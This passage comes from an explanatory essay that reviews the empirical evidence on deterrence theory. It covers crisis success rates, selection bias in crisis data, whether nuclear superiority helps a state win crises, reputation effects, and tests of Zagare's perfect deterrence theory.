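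Jervis accepts that the crash is the worst outcome for both sides, but rejects the idea that they race toward it like two drivers. These views are fairly compatible, because with a crash payoff of −1,000, both drivers swerve in 99.8 percent of games in the mixed equilibrium. A long period without crises is therefore weak evidence against Chicken's payoffs, and stronger evidence against the two pure equilibria, in which one side wins every time.

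Jervis also wanted more attention to rewards and reassurance, because a state that finds its situation intolerable may persuade itself that a challenge will work. Like Zagare, he thought deterrence theorists had neglected how satisfied states are with the status quo.

### Do commitment tactics work?

The best-known statistics on deterrence concern attempts to protect an ally from an attack that seems imminent. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett identified 58 such crises and judged that the deterrent threat succeeded in 34, or 59 percent. According to Fearon (2002), Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only 10 of the 58 as proper cases. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. If threats had succeeded in six of them, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent.

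Researchers also disagree about when deterrence has succeeded. Huth counts the Berlin crisis of 1948 as a success because it didn't lead to war. Zagare and Kilgour say that deterrence had already failed in one sense when the Soviet Union challenged the status quo.

In 1988, Huth found that defenders did best with a firm but flexible negotiating style and military moves that matched the attacker's. Hard-line commitments, such as throwing away the steering wheel in Chicken, are neither flexible nor matched to the opponent's moves. Huth's 1999 review of the research reached a similar conclusion, which Zagare reads as undermining many of Schelling's best-known recommendations.

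Vesna Danilovic's *When the Stakes Are High* (2002) examined confrontations between major powers from 1895 to 1985. In Zagare's summary, a state's interests in the region where the dispute took place predicted the outcome far better than its bargaining tactics did. This counts against the advice to throw out the steering wheel, but it fits Powell's model of brinkmanship, in which a side with more at stake will run a greater risk.

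The evidence against commitment tactics is limited in two ways. Snyder and Diesing found that leaders have seldom tried to bind themselves completely, so there may be few real cases that show whether doing so works. Crises also aren't a random sample of disputes. A strong commitment to defend an ally may deter many states before a crisis begins, so the challengers who remain may be unusually determined.

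| | Strong commitment | Weak commitment |
|---|---|---|
| States that start a crisis | 5 | 50 |
| States that attack despite the defender's threat | 4 | 25 |
| Success rate within crises | 20% | 50% |
| Attacks per 100 tempted states | 4 | 25 |

Strong commitments prevent most attacks, but a researcher who looked only at crises would conclude that they fail more often than weak ones, because only the most determined challengers are left to test them. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, used Huth and Russett's data to test a bargaining model that separates signals sent during a crisis from the strength and interests that both sides could see beforehand.

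Field thought Schelling had little influence on policy makers. But according to Texas National Security Review's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*, President Kennedy's reading during the Berlin crisis of 1961 included a memo in which Schelling argued for using nuclear weapons for different purposes than American strategists had in mind.

### Does a nuclear advantage help?

Most of this research is about stopping an action. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) instead collects more than 200 cases in which a state threatened force to make another state do something. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used this collection in the research that led to their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017). Threats by nuclear states succeeded about a fifth of the time, and threats by other states about a third. After allowing for other differences,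 they found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed. They argue that nuclear weapons are useful for self-defence but poor tools for taking things from others.

Matthew Kroenig disagrees. In a 2013 article, he studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. He explains this with the logic of Chicken. If a larger arsenal reduced the damage a state would suffer in a war from 10 to 8, its critical risk would rise from 18 to 22 percent, so it could press harder.

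The two studies address different questions. Many targets in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data had no nuclear weapons, so only one side risked nuclear attack. Their result is mainly evidence that nuclear threats against such targets lack credibility. Kroenig's crises are closer to Chicken, but there are far fewer of them, because his 52 observations count each of 26 pairs of states twice, once from each side. The United States was often the stronger side, which makes it hard to separate the effect of its arsenal from that of its wealth, alliances and conventional forces. Neither study justifies much confidence that having more warheads helps a state win crises.

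### Does backing down invite the next challenge?

Schelling counted reputation among the stakes in Chicken. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press tested how much reputation matters, using records of what leaders said about their opponents. He studied German views of Britain and France before the Second World War, and the Berlin and Cuban crises. He found that leaders judged threats mainly by their opponent's current power and interests, and gave little weight to past behaviour. Khrushchev let his deadlines over Berlin pass, but Western leaders kept taking his threats seriously as Soviet power grew.

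Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reached a different conclusion in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They analysed data on military disputes and found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges than states that had stood firm.

Both findings could be right, because Press looked at leaders who were already in a crisis, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo looked at who gets into one. With the running example's payoffs, a challenger should act if it thinks the chance of resistance is below 9 percent. A retreat that lowers that estimate from 15 to 5 percent therefore invites a challenge. Once the crisis begins, the challenger can see troops moving and hear what the other government says is at stake, so the old retreat may hardly matter. But states that back down may also be weaker, and attract more challenges for that reason.

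### Testing perfect deterrence theory

Zagare thinks the evidence favours his theory over the classical one. His largest example is a study by Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush (2003) of 2,536 settlements of conflicts between states from 1816 to 1992. They expected settlements that a winner imposed to last longer than negotiated ones, because an imposed settlement leaves only one side in a position to challenge it. They found strong support for this, even after allowing for relative strength, type of government and whether the conflict had been a war.

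The average has important exceptions, such as the settlement Austria-Hungary imposed on Russia and Serbia in 1909, which lasted five years. Chicken makes no prediction about how long a settlement will last, since the game ends when one driver swerves. The study shows that perfect deterrence theory explains more than Chicken does, but it does not show that Chicken gets a crisis wrong.

Quackenbush came closer to a direct test in 2011. He estimated how much each government valued each outcome, used a game from the theory to predict what pairs of states would do, and compared the predictions with what happened. He included pairs that had no crisis, which avoids the bias in the table of tempted attackers. The record "generally supported" the predictions. The result is only as reliable as his estimates of what governments want, which are the hardest part of any such test.

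Zagare (2013) also argues that Snyder and Diesing's cases support perfect deterrence theory. He reads them as showing that crises between two sides with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences tended to end in compromise, as the theory would suggest, and that crises with Chicken preferences didn't. Lockhart's classification of the same period gives the theory less support, because the two European crises that he thought involved two resolute sides led to the world wars. The theory can accommodate those wars, since it allows both peace and war as equilibria under the same conditions. This makes it more realistic than a theory that guarantees nuclear peace, but also harder to disprove with any single crisis.
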